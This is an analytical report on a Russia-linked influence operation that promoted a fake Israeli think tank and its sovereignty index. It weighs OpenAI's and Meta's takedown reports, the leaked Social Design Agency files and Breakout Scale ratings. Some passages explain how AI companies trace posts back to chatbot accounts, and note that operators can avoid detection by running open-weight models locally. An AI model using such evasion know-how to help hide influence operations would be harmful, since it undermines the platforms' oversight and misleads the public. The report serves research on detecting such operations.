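Meta stated as fact that the operators had created the institute and its index. OpenAI said it was "not in a position to determine" how the operators were related to the institute or to the people in Israel.

Meta may have seen more. For example, if the same people managed the institute's Facebook page and the invented analysts' Instagram accounts, that would be good evidence that they ran the institute's publicity. But Facebook's records would not normally show who registered the website or paid for the address in Tel Aviv, and Meta did not explain how it knew who had created the institute. Its conclusion may be right, but the published evidence better supports OpenAI's more limited one.

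The institute very likely had some connection to the operators. Their ChatGPT replies appeared on the institute's Substack account, and OpenAI referred to the "official" accounts when it discussed their subscribers. Unless impostors ran those accounts, somebody at the institute either worked with the operators or was one of them.

That leaves two main possibilities. Russians may have created the institute and recruited a few Israelis to represent it, which would fit Meta's account. Or people in Israel may have founded it and then hired or accepted help from Russia. The "Svetofor" translation error is consistent with both.

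VSquare found that a founder registered a "Burke International Institute" in Israel in July 2025. This is probably the same organisation as the International Burke Institute. Its website puts the words in a different order, but the institute called itself "The Burke International Institute (IBI)" in a statement that The Jerusalem Post quoted.

The registration came five months after somebody registered the website. It means at least one person was willing to sign as founder under Israeli law, but a founder can act for somebody else. The registration does not show who had the idea or supplied the money, and a legally registered institute can still be a front. According to VSquare's headline, a journalist admitted receiving cash to promote the institute, so somebody had a budget for promotion.

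OpenAI wrote only that the people in Israel "may" have represented the institute. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported this as fact and also referred to interviews, which OpenAI did not mention.

### Der Spiegel and Dor Moriah

According to Ynet, the German magazine Der Spiegel reported that online evidence linked the institute to Dor Moriah, an Israeli charity whose managers are Israelis with Russian and Ukrainian backgrounds. Der Spiegel also reported alleged ties between the charity and the Russian Foreign Ministry. Neither the charity nor the institute answered the magazine's request for comment.

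Ynet did not describe the online evidence, so its strength is unknown. If both organisations used the same private server, or the same person registered both websites, they probably shared staff or management. A link from one website to the other would show much less. One public sign of a connection is the Foreign Policy Blogs article about Hungary, which mentioned that Dor Moriah's experts had discussed the index. That shows only that the two organisations belonged to the same professional circles.

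The charity Dor Moriah's analytical centre surveyed 1,009 Israelis in January 2026 for a project called "Haifa Format". Jankelowitz used the survey in *The Gap between Perception and Reality*, a blog post on The Times of Israel's website. The survey's stated margin of error, 3.1 percentage points, is correct for a random sample of that size.

Another article, JNS's *Israelis and the Syrian crisis*, drew on a survey Dor Moriah conducted a month earlier. Asked who could best contain Türkiye, 55% of respondents chose the United States and about 6.5% chose Russia. The article took the small figure for Russia as a sign that Israelis were overlooking the countries best placed to contain Türkiye. That is a favourable view of Russia's role, but many Israelis have long argued that their country needs good relations with Moscow because of Syria, so it does not show that anybody at the charity takes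 instructions from a ministry.

The suggested link between the institute and the Russian government therefore depends on two uncertain claims, that the institute was connected with the charity and that the charity had ties to the ministry. If each claim were independently 70% likely to be true, the chance of both being true would be about half (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). "Ties" can also mean anything from attending an embassy reception to taking orders. Even if both claims were true, they would not show that the ministry used the charity to direct the institute.

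### A leaked plan for an institute in Haifa

Three months before OpenAI's announcement, journalists published a Russian plan for a research institute in Israel that resembled the Burke Institute. *Leaked Kremlin Files Reveal Russian Plot to Spread Chaos Across Europe* (Blau, 2026), written for the Israeli investigative outlet Shomrim, described the plan. It came from files that the news site Delfi Estonia had obtained and shared with other newsrooms. Much of the material is correspondence of Sofia Zakharova, an official in President Vladimir Putin's administration, some of it with the SDA.

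According to Blau, the SDA had recognised that its propaganda lacked a "legitimate information source" and a "journalistic pretext", and that without them it could not get into the news or reach influential people. The proposed remedy was an institute that Israeli citizens with degrees in politics, sociology, economics and philosophy would set up and run. They would publish dozens of papers, studies and videos a month, which Israeli and foreign media could quote as coming from a "reputable source".

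Offices in Haifa, legal registration, equipment and the salaries of three Israeli founders would cost about 8.8 million rubles, or $125,000, for the first six months. Producing and promoting content would cost another 3 million rubles a month. The six-month total would be about 26.8 million rubles, or $380,000 at Blau's exchange rate, two-thirds of it for content and promotion.

An earlier JAMnews article, *Leak reveals secret documents on Russia’s hybrid attacks against Armenia*, put the running costs of a centre in Israel at 1.5 million rubles a month, which matches 8.8 million over six months. The files also include a cost of 5 million rubles a month for an "Anti-Globalism" institute in Egypt, so the planners were considering the same idea in more than one country.

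#### Was it ever set up?

Blau found no indication in the documents that anyone had established the Haifa institute. JAMnews wrote that the monthly costs of a centre in Israel "reached" 1.5 million rubles and that the files detail payments for such centres' services, which could mean one had been operating. But it also referred to pricing documents and did not say whether anyone had made the payments.

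Accounts of other plans in the leak also conflict. Blau wrote that the Russians had defaced a statue of Charles de Gaulle in Paris and launched sex dolls into the Seine. *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal ‘Cognitive Strikes’ on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026) described both as plans that had either never happened or never made the news.

They also warned that many of the files have no clear author and could have come from the SDA, the presidential administration or somebody else. The administration and the SDA did not respond to questions about the leak.

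#### The missing date

Neither Blau nor JAMnews gives a date for the proposal, but it was written no later than 18 May 2026, when JAMnews published its article. Laine and colleagues reported that the files cover the SDA's work throughout 2025 and its plans for 2026, and that one strategy document dates from May 2023.

The proposal's date would help show whether it led to the institute. If it was written before the Burke website was registered in February 2025, the institute could have grown out of it, with Tel Aviv in place of Haifa. If it was written in 2026, when the institute already had a website full of articles, it must have been for another body. The SDA was interested in Israel well before either date. Shomrim's *Russia’s Influence Campaign in Israel*, based on an earlier leak, reported plans for a new party for Russian-speaking Israelis that would win "three or four seats in the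 Knesset", the Israeli parliament.

#### Likenesses and differences

| | Haifa proposal | International Burke Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Rented offices in Haifa | An address in Tel Aviv |
| People | Three salaried Israeli founders | No leader named on the website; a founder registered a body of nearly the same name |
| Output | Dozens of papers, studies and videos a month | Copied articles, country reports and an index |
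| Use in the media | A source for Israeli and foreign media to quote | Writers cited the index in five outlets |
| Money | About 4.5 million rubles a month | About $6,400 on Facebook and Instagram advertisements; other spending unknown |

The most striking similarity is the location, Israel. Influence operations have invented research bodies in many countries, but few are known to have put one there. Still, Israel would have appealed to any Russian planner who wanted a think tank with a Western address, because many qualified people there speak Russian and can legally found an organisation. Two groups could therefore have chosen it independently.

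The institute's most distinctive features, its index and its list of famous scholars, do not appear in Blau's description of the proposal. The proposal also called for Israeli academics to produce the research, whereas the institute mostly copied other people's articles, at least in OpenAI's sample.

The name of Dor Moriah's "Haifa Format" project is not evidence of a connection between the charity and the proposal. Haifa is one of Israel's largest cities and has many Russian-speaking residents, and Blau does not mention the charity.

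The SDA did build another fake think tank. Its list of projects for 2026, translated into English in *Projects 2026* on Khodorkovsky's blog, includes a think-tank website already running in English, with German, French and Spanish versions to follow. Laine and colleagues identified a site in the leak's screenshots as the World Center for Strategic Studies. The site was registered on 30 March 2026 and published unsigned analyses.

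Each of the four language versions was to publish 50 summaries or reworked versions of respected think tanks' reports every month, "on topics favorable to us", as well as six original articles and two original reports. Like the Burke Institute, the site would have relied mostly on other people's research. But the SDA wanted to rewrite that research and publish it anonymously, while the institute copied whole articles and published them alongside real scholars' names. The institute also published texts of no obvious use to Russia, such as Samad's study of Pakistan.

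The list of eight projects includes neither the Haifa plan nor the Burke Institute. This doesn't show that the SDA was not running the institute in 2026, because the list is incomplete. It also omits Doppelganger, which Meta saw return in March of that year.

The reports on the leak from May 2026 do not name the Burke Institute, and OpenAI and Meta do not mention the Haifa proposal. United24 Media's *Russia Infiltrates AI and Search Engines With Massive Fabricated News Network*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting on the same files, also gives the World Center as its example of a fictitious think tank. The case for connecting the proposal to the institute therefore rests on the resemblance between them. The proposal is much better evidence that people working for the Kremlin saw value in an Israeli think tank than that they created the Burke Institute.

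### Whether the Russian state directed it

OpenAI and Meta said the operators were in Russia but did not say they worked for the government. Brandt, too, wrote only that the institute "appears to sit at the center of a Russian influence operation". These descriptions would fit an intelligence officer, a contractor or a businessman hoping to impress officials.

Two October headlines made stronger claims. VSquare called the institute a "Fake Russian Think Tank", which is close to what Meta had already reported. The Insider called it "Kremlin-linked", which is a claim about ties to the Russian state and so needs different evidence.

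The SDA files contain an example of such evidence. According to Laine and colleagues, Zakharova told coworkers in one chat, "We're waiting for the go-ahead from SVK", the initials of Sergei Kiriyenko, the deputy head of Putin's administration. An FBI agent testified in 2024 that the SDA was under the administration's "direction and control". Neither OpenAI nor Meta published a message, contract or payment that connects an official to the Burke Institute.

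There are reasons to suspect that Russian officials were involved. The campaign promoted a ranking that put Russia above every EU country, attacked governments that support Ukraine, and lasted for months with no obvious commercial purpose. The Russian state has also used think tanks in this way before. In *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination*, gnidaproject mentioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a self-described think tank that, according to the US Treasury, received money and guidance from a unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service.

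gnidaproject, a group of independent researchers, also concluded that Zakharova coordinates all the contractors who produce Russian propaganda for foreign audiences, not just the SDA. If so, an official who liked the Haifa proposal could have given the idea to another company. This would explain both the resemblance and Meta's failure to name the SDA, but it is speculation, and no published document supports it.

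A private origin is also possible. Russian political consultants compete for state contracts, and one of them might have built the institute to show what they could do. A wealthy supporter of the government might have paid for it. The campaign's arguments would have been much the same whether the state or a private backer was behind it, so its pro-Russian content can't show who ordered it. State direction is plausible, but the companies' published evidence does not establish it.

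### The institute's reply

In a statement on 26 August 2026, which The Jerusalem Post quoted, the institute said it "strongly rejects" what Le Monde had written the day before. The institute objected that the newspaper had "implicitly" linked it to foreign information operations.

Le Monde took part in the reporting on the SDA leak in May, according to Khodorkovsky's blog, so its journalists may have known about the Haifa proposal. But The Jerusalem Post described the August article as based on OpenAI's findings and did not mention the proposal.

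The institute's main defence is that other people's use of its work does not prove cooperation or funding, which is right as a general principle. A British university does not become part of a Russian operation when a Russian embassy quotes one of its studies, and it usually cannot stop the embassy from doing so.

OpenAI was cautious about who was behind the institute, which works in the institute's favor. Ynet similarly wrote that the evidence showed a campaign from Russia that used and promoted the institute, but did not conclusively prove that Moscow had created and controlled it.

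But the argument could apply only to outsiders, such as a stranger who shared an article on LinkedIn. It does not explain the replies that the operators wrote with ChatGPT and that then appeared on the institute's own Substack account. To explain those, the institute would have to say that the account was not its own, that somebody had taken it over, or that it had hired the writers without knowing who they were.

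The institute also defended its choice of Israel, partly by saying it was a good place to examine "prevailing international interpretations" critically. An institute that criticises NATO and the EU has an understandable reason to work in a country that belongs to neither. The Haifa proposal also described advantages of working in Israel, but a location that suits a front often suits a genuine think tank too, so the choice proves little either way.

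The statement appeared a day before Meta's report, so it could not respond to the accusation that people in Russia had created the institute. In the passages that the two news outlets quoted, the institute also did not explain why it had published other people's articles under false names, or why it had listed UNICEF, which denied any partnership.

The institute has also not said who leads it, and it did not immediately answer Quiroz-Gutierrez's email. Reporters therefore had no director to ask who paid for the website, who recruited the people in Israel, or who had the password to the Substack account. The institute could clear up much of this by publishing its registration papers, its financial accounts and the name of its leader.

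## How the campaign was found and what the bans stopped

### From social media posts to the website

OpenAI's investigation started with AI-generated social media posts. Ynet reported that the company's security teams traced the posts to the ChatGPT accounts that had produced them. The investigators could then see what else those accounts had requested, such as the logos for the Telegram channels. The posts also promoted articles on the institute's website, which OpenAI examined next.

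OpenAI confirmed the starting point but gave hardly any dates. It described the list of experts as it stood on 17 July, so it was probably already examining the website 39 days before the announcement. It did not say how it noticed the posts. A user or another company may have sent a tip, or OpenAI's own monitoring may have flagged the accounts, since a request in Russian to hide signs of Russian authorship is unusual enough to notice. In the second case, the investigators would have found the accounts before the posts, the reverse of the order Ynet described.

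To connect a post with an account, investigators can search the company's stored outputs for a sentence from the post, or search the internet for a sentence from an output. A match of forty words is stronger evidence than a match of five, because two people are unlikely to write the same forty words in a row by chance. In its "Helgoland Bite" case, OpenAI looked beyond its own service and confirmed that texts from the banned accounts had appeared on a Telegram channel. Matching is harder if the operators rewrite or translate the text before they post it.

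These records can also show when one user is behind posts that seem to come from several people. United24 Media described OpenAI's findings about accounts linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian media operation. A single prompt had produced seven draft posts, and different X accounts later published six of them. OpenAI could see that one user had asked for all six, which on X would have looked like posts from six people who happened to agree.

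### How the use of ChatGPT led to the website

OpenAI's models had not written the articles on the institute's website, so the site alone would have given the company little reason to investigate. If the operators had written their posts by hand, OpenAI might never have heard of the institute. But they used ChatGPT for the posts, which directed people to the website, so anyone investigating the posts would soon find it. OpenAI concluded that even a supporting use of AI can expose a whole operation.

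As far as OpenAI knew, nobody had reported the campaign before, although the institute had been publishing since the autumn of 2025. The scholars on its list had not noticed the campaign, and several outlets had published articles about the institute's index. Without the ChatGPT accounts, the institute could probably have continued for some time.

It is harder to say how often this happens, because OpenAI can count only the operations it catches. Suppose ten operations use ChatGPT for their posts and OpenAI finds two. Those two would look like proof that using ChatGPT is risky for propagandists, even though the other eight would have gone undetected.

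Operators can also avoid leaving such records by downloading open-weight models and running them on their own computers, where no company holds the prompts. The best of these models trail the leading commercial ones, but they are good enough to write short comments in fluent English. The people who promoted the institute seem to have chosen ChatGPT for convenience, but more careful operators might run their own models.

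### What Meta removed

OpenAI shared information with Meta, but only Meta mentioned this publicly. Neither company said what the information was. It could have been a list of Facebook posts, some account names or just the website's address. OpenAI almost certainly shared it before making its own announcement, because Meta published its findings two days later, which is very little time to investigate a network, remove it and write up the results.

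Meta removed 7 Facebook accounts, 9 Pages and 8 Instagram accounts. A Page is a public profile for an organisation or brand that people manage from their own Facebook accounts, so seven accounts were enough to run all nine. The network had spent about $6,400 on advertising. Meta says its automated systems block many such advertisements before they run, but at least some of these must have run, because Meta normally charges only for advertisements it shows.

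The network was small but spent a fair amount for its size, about $270 for each account or Page that Meta removed. An Israeli network in the same report had 1,263 accounts and Pages but spent only about $100 in total. Its operators used many automated accounts to make their main accounts look popular, while the people promoting the institute evidently preferred to pay for attention. A Russian network with 41 accounts, Pages and groups, aimed at Ukraine, Moldova, the Middle East and Africa, spent much more, about $27,600.

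Meta takes down a network's advertisements along with its accounts. It blocked web addresses used by a terrorist group in Pakistan and Afghanistan, but it did not say whether it had also blocked links to the institute's website. If it had not, any Facebook user could still share the institute's articles after the removals.

### What stayed online

The bans took away the operators' writing tool, at least until they found another. The bans did not affect whoever filled the website, because that person had not needed ChatGPT. Brandt found the site still adding material on 3 September, and International Business Times published its article promoting the index on 14 September.

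| Part of the campaign | Who could act | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT accounts | OpenAI | Banned |
| Facebook and Instagram accounts and Pages | Meta | 24 removed |
| Posts on X, LinkedIn and Substack | The three companies | No announced action |
| A dozen Telegram channels | Telegram | No announced action |
| The institute's website | Domain registrar or web host | Still online in early October; a parody from 22 October |
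| *The Sovereignty Gap* | APSA Preprints | No announced action |

X, LinkedIn, Substack and Telegram may have acted without announcing it, since platforms close many accounts every day and rarely explain individual cases. They had evidence to act on, including OpenAI's screenshots and the threat indicators that Meta had posted on GitHub. OpenAI had contacted Meta directly but did not say whether it had done the same with any of these four companies.

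A registrar, the company through which a website's owner registers its address, can disrupt an operation more than a social media platform can. Meta made this point about online scams, saying that a handful of registrars had registered the web addresses it blocked and could refuse to register such addresses. But registrars usually have a clearer reason to act against fraud than against propaganda or a false list of experts. Nobody has reported that the institute's registrar took action.

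The operators of the American Political Science Association's server could reasonably keep *The Sovereignty Gap* up if its authors exist, perhaps with a note about the institute, and withdraw it if they don't. The operators have not said whether they have checked that the authors exist.

The first known interruption to the website was the boxer-shorts parody of 22 October, 58 days after OpenAI's announcement. Whoever posted it already controlled the site, had gained control of it, or had help from someone who controlled it.

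### Whether the operators will come back

Meta does not expect removals to end operations like this one. It wrote that disruption "displaces threats" and rarely eliminates them, though it makes them more expensive to run. Its main Russian example is Doppelganger, which disappeared from Meta's platforms in late January 2026 and returned in March with the same methods and a new target, Hungary. In late May it went back to targeting France and Germany. The organisations behind it had meanwhile started several smaller campaigns that worked in different ways.

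Meta credits its steady pressure for this change and believes the pressure lowers the quality of the campaigns. That may be true, but Meta did not explain why Doppelganger stopped for more than a month. A pause caused by a lack of money or a reorganisation would have looked the same to outsiders.

OpenAI has also seen operators return. It reported on "Stop News" in 2024 and found the operation active again in 2025, now with more short videos. Contractors who make their living from such work have a strong incentive to replace a closed account. The people in Russia who promoted the institute could have done so within a day, using a new VPN connection or another company's model, but nobody has reported whether they did.

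The publicity probably hurt the operators more than the bans did. A ChatGPT account costs little to replace, but the institute had spent most of a year building a website and getting its index into other publications. Since August, anyone who searches for its name can find the accusations. The September article shows that the accusations did not deter everyone. The operators could also start again under another name and quickly copy 34 articles again.

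### Detection by behaviour

Meta says it can still catch influence operations that use AI by watching how their accounts behave. Pages in one Russian network were inactive for months, then changed their names at the same moment, just before a campaign about the Hungarian election. Accounts in a network from Ukraine and Bulgaria posted identical messages within very short periods. A better language model would have made the messages read more naturally without hiding either pattern.

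The institute's network is weak evidence for this argument because Meta found it only after OpenAI had shared information. Meta credited such signals with identifying all the networks in its report, which could still be true if OpenAI's tip led Meta to one account and that account's connections led to the rest. But Meta's systems had apparently not detected the network on their own, even though it was buying advertisements from Meta. The Iranian network that posed as American students and activists is better evidence, because Meta found it through an internal investigation.

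Like OpenAI, Meta knows only about the networks it has caught, so its report cannot show what share of all networks it misses. A separate team could estimate that share by secretly setting up fake networks and counting how many the company's investigators detect. Meta does not expect the defenders' advantage to last indefinitely. It is most concerned about operators who automate the whole process, from writing posts to publishing them, and can then change their methods faster than investigators can follow.

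### The case for regular reports

Brandt wants AI companies to report on influence operations regularly, partly so that journalists and researchers can follow up on the leads. Over time the reports would also become a public record of foreign interference, which would help governments deal with current campaigns and prepare for later ones.

What happened after OpenAI's announcement supports the argument. Journalists who followed it up obtained denials from scholars and supposed partners, and those denials are now some of the best public evidence against the institute.

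Brandt's model is the social media companies. Meta, one of them, took about two and a half years to start reporting regularly. It lists an update on information operations from September 2017, followed by announcements of individual removals over the next two years. From March 2020 it published a summary in most months, and in 2022 it changed to quarterly reports. It has since reported less often, publishing nothing in the series between May and December 2025, and now reports twice a year. A network that Meta removes just after one report may therefore go unmentioned for six months.

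OpenAI already publishes such cases several times a year. Google does too, for example in *The Bear Necessities* (Sadowski and Wahlstrom, 2026), a survey of pro-Russian influence operations. Brandt's proposal would therefore most affect the AI companies that publish little or only when it suits them.

More reports would also mean more campaigns examined by two companies, each with its own records. According to the Nigerian newspaper Vanguard, OpenAI described a campaign called "No Bell" in February 2026, and Meta removed 37 Facebook accounts and 29 Pages from a Russian network that had spread the campaign's content. No Bell, too, used fake think tank websites, and the news portal MSN republished some of its articles.

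Even if companies published on a schedule, they would still choose the cases. A company might leave out an operation that embarrassed it, involved an important customer or made a dull story. Readers also can't tell what a change in the number of reported operations means. If a company reported five Russian operations one year and ten the next, Russia might have become more active, or the company might have hired more investigators. It would help if companies published their rules for choosing cases and the number of investigations they closed without a report.

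Regular reports also wouldn't let outsiders check the account data. Readers couldn't verify the accusations, and an institute that had nothing to do with Russia couldn't examine the evidence against it. The companies have good reasons to keep much of this material private. It contains personal information, and a full account of how they identified the operators would help others avoid detection.

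A company could instead let a few independent researchers inspect the records under a confidentiality agreement and publish their own conclusions. It could also release some of the prompts with personal details removed. In the institute's case, it could start with the request to hide signs of Russian authorship.

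## How far the campaign reached and why it matters

The campaign seems to have had a small audience. OpenAI reported that typical posts got few views and that the institute's official accounts had few subscribers, but gave no numbers for either. The operation's Telegram channels had more followers, generally 10,000 to 20,000 each.

Meta counted about 200 accounts that followed at least one of the network's Facebook Pages, and about 200 that followed at least one of its Instagram accounts. Some people may have followed both, so the combined following was about 400 at most. Other networks in Meta's report attracted far more followers for their money:

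| Network | Followers on Facebook and Instagram | Advertising | Spending per follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burke Institute | 400 | $6,400 | $16.00 |
| Russian network aimed at Hungary | 15,200 | $1,400 | $0.09 |
| Russian network aimed at Ukraine, Moldova, the Middle East and Africa | 64,600 | $27,600 | $0.43 |
| Network in France and Spain, probably working for Russians | 189,600 | $21,400 | $0.11 |

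The institute may have run its advertisements to bring people to its website rather than to win followers. If Meta charged $10 per thousand showings, $6,400 would have paid for 640,000 showings, many of them to the same people. Meta did not say how often the advertisements ran, so they could have reached many more people than the follower counts suggest.

### Why followers are not readers

The operation's dozen Telegram channels, with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, would have 120,000 to 240,000 subscriptions in total. The number of people who read the posts could be much lower, because some followers may have muted the channels and some may follow several of them.

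Some followers may be fake. People can buy followers in bulk, and the Israeli network in Meta's report used automated accounts to make its main accounts look popular. Telegram normally shows how many views each channel post gets, which gives a rough check. For example, a channel with 15,000 followers but 200 views per post would have a mostly fake or inactive audience. OpenAI did not publish view counts for the channels.

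The Telegram figures are also a poor measure of the institute's own reach, because only some of the channels mentioned it, and only sometimes. For example, a German who read Lahme Ente every day may never have come across the Burke index.

Views can also exceed followers, because platforms recommend videos and posts to people who don't follow the account. In its 2025 account of "Stop News", OpenAI described YouTube and TikTok channels with about 1,900 followers each, whose videos had between 87 and 63,300 views. A view doesn't mean that someone watched to the end or agreed with the video.

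### The six categories of the Breakout Scale

In *The Breakout Scale* (2020), Ben Nimmo proposed rating influence operations by how far their material visibly spreads, because investigators seldom know what an operation was trying to achieve and can't interview everyone who saw it. Nimmo, who later joined OpenAI as an investigator, wanted researchers to be able to compare operations as soon as they found them, using evidence that others could check.

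| Category | How far the operation spreads |
|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Mainstream media amplify it |
| Five | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it |
| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence |

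The institute's campaign was clearly above Category One, since OpenAI found its posts on five platforms and Meta found the network on others. Choosing between Categories Two and Three is harder because the choice depends on the audience. A community is, roughly, a group of users who share an interest or outlook. The Telegram channels dealt with five countries, which suggests several communities. But if most of their followers were fake, or if the channels mostly shared the same pro-Russian readers, Category Two would fit better.

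OpenAI placed the campaign at the lower end of Category Three, citing "some indications of breakout to authentic audiences", but did not say what those indications were. It put the "Helgoland Bite" operation near the top of Category Two because it saw little authentic engagement, even though an X account in that operation had more than 27,000 followers and a Telegram channel had 1,755. In the institute's case, OpenAI either saw better engagement or gave more weight to the number and variety of the Telegram channels.

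Category Five would require a prominent person to promote the material. Listing Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky as experts does not count, because neither is known to have shared anything from the institute. No known policy decision or violence would justify Category Six. OpenAI's bans were a concrete action, but they were a response to the deception, and counting them would give the highest rating to every operation that a company closed.

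### Would the outside articles justify Category Four?

The articles about the index in established outlets are the best argument for a higher rating. Israel National News published another, bringing the known total to 13 articles in six outlets. The article compared Iran, which it said had turned sanctions into "a system of resilience", with Italy, which it described as constrained by the European Union. This argument is unusual for an Israeli news site and resembles the institute's own text, which calls Italy and Slovakia "Hostage-Countries".

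Under Nimmo's definition, an operation reaches Category Four only if mainstream media amplify it. A news story by a reporter who had found the index would clearly meet that test. In this campaign, writers such as Avraham brought the index to the outlets themselves, and no reporter is known to have picked it up from them.

OpenAI has been less strict in the past. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) rated the "No Bell" operation at the low end of Category Four because African news sites had published some of its articles. Many of them carried the byline of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen who worked for the "International Centre for Political and Strategic Studies". OpenAI found no trace of Godsin in the university's library or Norway's national research archive. His supposed photograph also appeared on a St Petersburg law student's profile.

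The operators of No Bell placed those articles themselves, so OpenAI evidently does not require a reporter to find the material independently. But OpenAI tied the articles to No Bell by matching them with text from ChatGPT. It reported no such match for the pieces about the Burke index, and Avraham, unlike Godsin, is a real person.

If the writers acted on their own, their articles were weak amplification, and Category Three is reasonable. If evidence emerges that the operators arranged the articles, OpenAI would have to move the case to the low end of Category Four to be consistent with No Bell.

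A campaign can rate higher on the scale by getting into a newspaper, even if hardly anyone reads the article, so a higher category would not mean a bigger audience. OpenAI rated No Bell above the Rybar operation, although No Bell's most popular Facebook Page had about 3,000 followers and Rybar's main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million.

### Earlier Russian operations

OpenAI has rated several Russia-linked cases on the same scale, which makes them easier to compare. It calls the Rybar case "Fish Food" because *rybar* means "fisherman" and the users fed text to the network.

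| Operation | Main method | Use of OpenAI's models | Reach | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop News, 2024 | Websites posing as news outlets in Africa and the UK | Articles, comments and many images | 2,100 followers on Facebook and Instagram; mostly under 100 on each X account | Three, later Two |
| Stop News, 2025 | The same news brands, plus short videos | Video scripts, translations and prompts for other models | 172 followers on the main X account; 255,000 views on YouTube | Two |
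| Helgoland Bite, 2025 | A supposedly local German news channel and an X account | German posts and a profile picture | 1,755 followers on Telegram; over 27,000 on X | Upper Two |
| Fish Food, 2026 | Rybar's own accounts and others with no declared link to it | Batches of posts in several languages, and some videos | 1.4 million followers on the main Telegram channel | Top of Three |
| Burke Institute, 2026 | A think tank with an index and copied articles | Promotional posts, replies and logos | 10,000 to 20,000 followers on most Telegram channels; at most 400 on Facebook and Instagram | Lower Three |

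The change in Stop News's rating shows the risk of judging an operation soon after its discovery. In 2024, OpenAI found that a school in Wales, a church in Yorkshire and an association of chambers of commerce in California had apparently formed "information partnerships" with the operation's fake news sites. Notices about the partnerships appeared on the partners' websites. OpenAI took this as a sign that real people were engaging with the operation and rated it Category Three.

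VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, and other researchers later found that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators seem to have exploited technical flaws to add the notices without the website administrators' knowledge. OpenAI then lowered its rating to Category Two. If the Telegram channels' followers turned out to be mostly fake, OpenAI might have to lower the institute's rating for the same reason.

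The case also qualifies OpenAI's claim that the institute was unusually elaborate. The Burke Institute listed UNICEF on its own website, and a reader could have exposed the claim by asking UNICEF, whereas the Welsh school's website would have seemed to confirm the claim to anyone who checked it. The institute had more parts than Stop News, including an index and hundreds of supposed experts, but its use of UNICEF's name was a cruder deception.

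A German-language site in the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, regularly copied Helgoland Bite's Telegram posts word for word. That spread the material further, but reposts by another propaganda site are poor evidence of a real audience.

Fish Food could rely on a following that Rybar had built without OpenAI's models. The network also had much larger plans. One user asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services that Rybar could offer clients, including networks of social media accounts and paid articles in French-language media. Other prompts concerned election interference in Africa, and the most ambitious project had an annual budget of up to $600,000. OpenAI found no activity in Africa that matched these plans, and no mainstream outlets repeating the operation's posts.

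### Does the infrastructure matter more than the audience?

OpenAI argued that the institute mattered less for its audience than for "the infrastructure it had built". The website, the supposed experts and the index could support a much larger campaign later. Brandt agreed that the infrastructure was notable even though the reach was not.

Most social media posts disappear from people's feeds within days, but a ranking can be useful for years. Someone who later wants to argue that Germany has lost its independence can cite the index without having to create one.

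An operation can also reach people through channels that already have an audience. In the Fish Food case, a user gave ChatGPT an article from REST Media, an outlet that researchers have linked to Rybar, and asked for comments about it. Three Telegram channels then posted three of the comments with links to the article. Nobody has reported that Rybar promoted the Burke index in the same way, but if it had, a single post on its main channel could have reached more people than all the institute's known accounts.

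A think tank may not need many readers if a few of them are officials or editors. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a paper for a 2026 machine learning conference, argues that the Breakout Scale works for operations that seek to go viral, but less well for those that don't need wide exposure. The paper proposes also looking at how operators become part of a community, how individuals interact with AI, and what information AI models have absorbed.

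The last of these could matter for the institute because a chatbot that treated the index as an ordinary source could repeat its scores to people who had never visited the website. OpenAI and Meta did not report testing whether chatbots do this. Researchers could ask several chatbots which countries are the most sovereign and record how often the Burke index appears in the answers, with and without a warning about its origin.

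The campaign built infrastructure that could persuade people, but it may not have persuaded anyone. The institute had most of a year to attract attention before OpenAI exposed it, yet its index spread mainly through one writer's articles. The more famous people it named and the partners it claimed were also a weakness, because they could deny the connection as soon as a journalist asked.

The Insider reported that somebody turned the institute's website into a parody in October, replacing the country rankings with pictures of Ilya Gambashidze, the head of the Social Design Agency, in boxer shorts. Whoever made the parody may have blamed Gambashidze for the institute, but it is not evidence that his agency ran it.

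OpenAI and Brandt also had reasons to find the case important. OpenAI was announcing the success of its own investigation, and Brandt's think tank had a stake in the case. But both acknowledged that the campaign, with a few thousand followers, had limited reach, which makes their judgement easier to trust.

### Nobody has shown a change in opinion

The Breakout Scale cannot show whether the campaign changed anyone's mind. Analysts can use it without measuring changes in people's behaviour, which Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* describes as its advantage. EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* compares the scale with other methods and notes that they use various terms, including "impact", "effect" and "effectiveness", so readers can easily mistake a rating of how far something spread for a finding about its effects.

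OpenAI, Meta and Brandt cite no evidence that the institute changed anyone's opinion, and the known numbers make a large effect on Facebook and Instagram unlikely. If all 400 followers were real people who read about the index, and one in 20 thought less of NATO as a result, that would be 20 people. The effect on Telegram could be larger, but many followers of a channel that attacks Ukraine every day probably agreed with it already.

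Researchers could test how persuasive the material is by showing one of the institute's country reports to a random half of a group and an unrelated text to the other half, then asking everyone the same questions about NATO and the EU. With 1,000 people in each half, they would usually detect a difference of about six percentage points but could easily miss a difference of two or three. They could also remove the institute's name from some copies of the report to see whether the appearance of expertise matters. The results would only show how the report affects people who read it.

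The false listings and credits harmed some people regardless of how many others saw them. That harm is a good reason to expose the campaign, but it is not evidence that the campaign influenced public opinion.

News coverage exposing the campaign may have reached more people than the campaign did. Le Monde, Fortune, Ynet and The Jerusalem Post all covered the case within days, and each has far more readers than the few hundred people who follow the institute on Facebook and Instagram. The comparison with the Telegram channels or the advertisements is less certain because no outlet has published reader numbers for its article.

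Most of those readers read that the institute was probably a fraud, but some may remember the name or the ranking and forget the accusation. The articles could also help the operators impress a client who counts press mentions without reading them. But investigators have to name the index to warn editors about it.

### How much AI added

The institute did not need AI for its copied articles or false listings, and a spreadsheet is enough to calculate an index. ChatGPT did save the operators time on writing. If a fluent writer needs ten minutes for a short post, the model would have saved about 17 hours per hundred posts, less the time spent on prompts. It also let operators whose English may have been poor reply naturally to Substack users. OpenAI did not say how many posts the operators generated, but the posts got few views, so much of the labour saved would have been wasted anyway.

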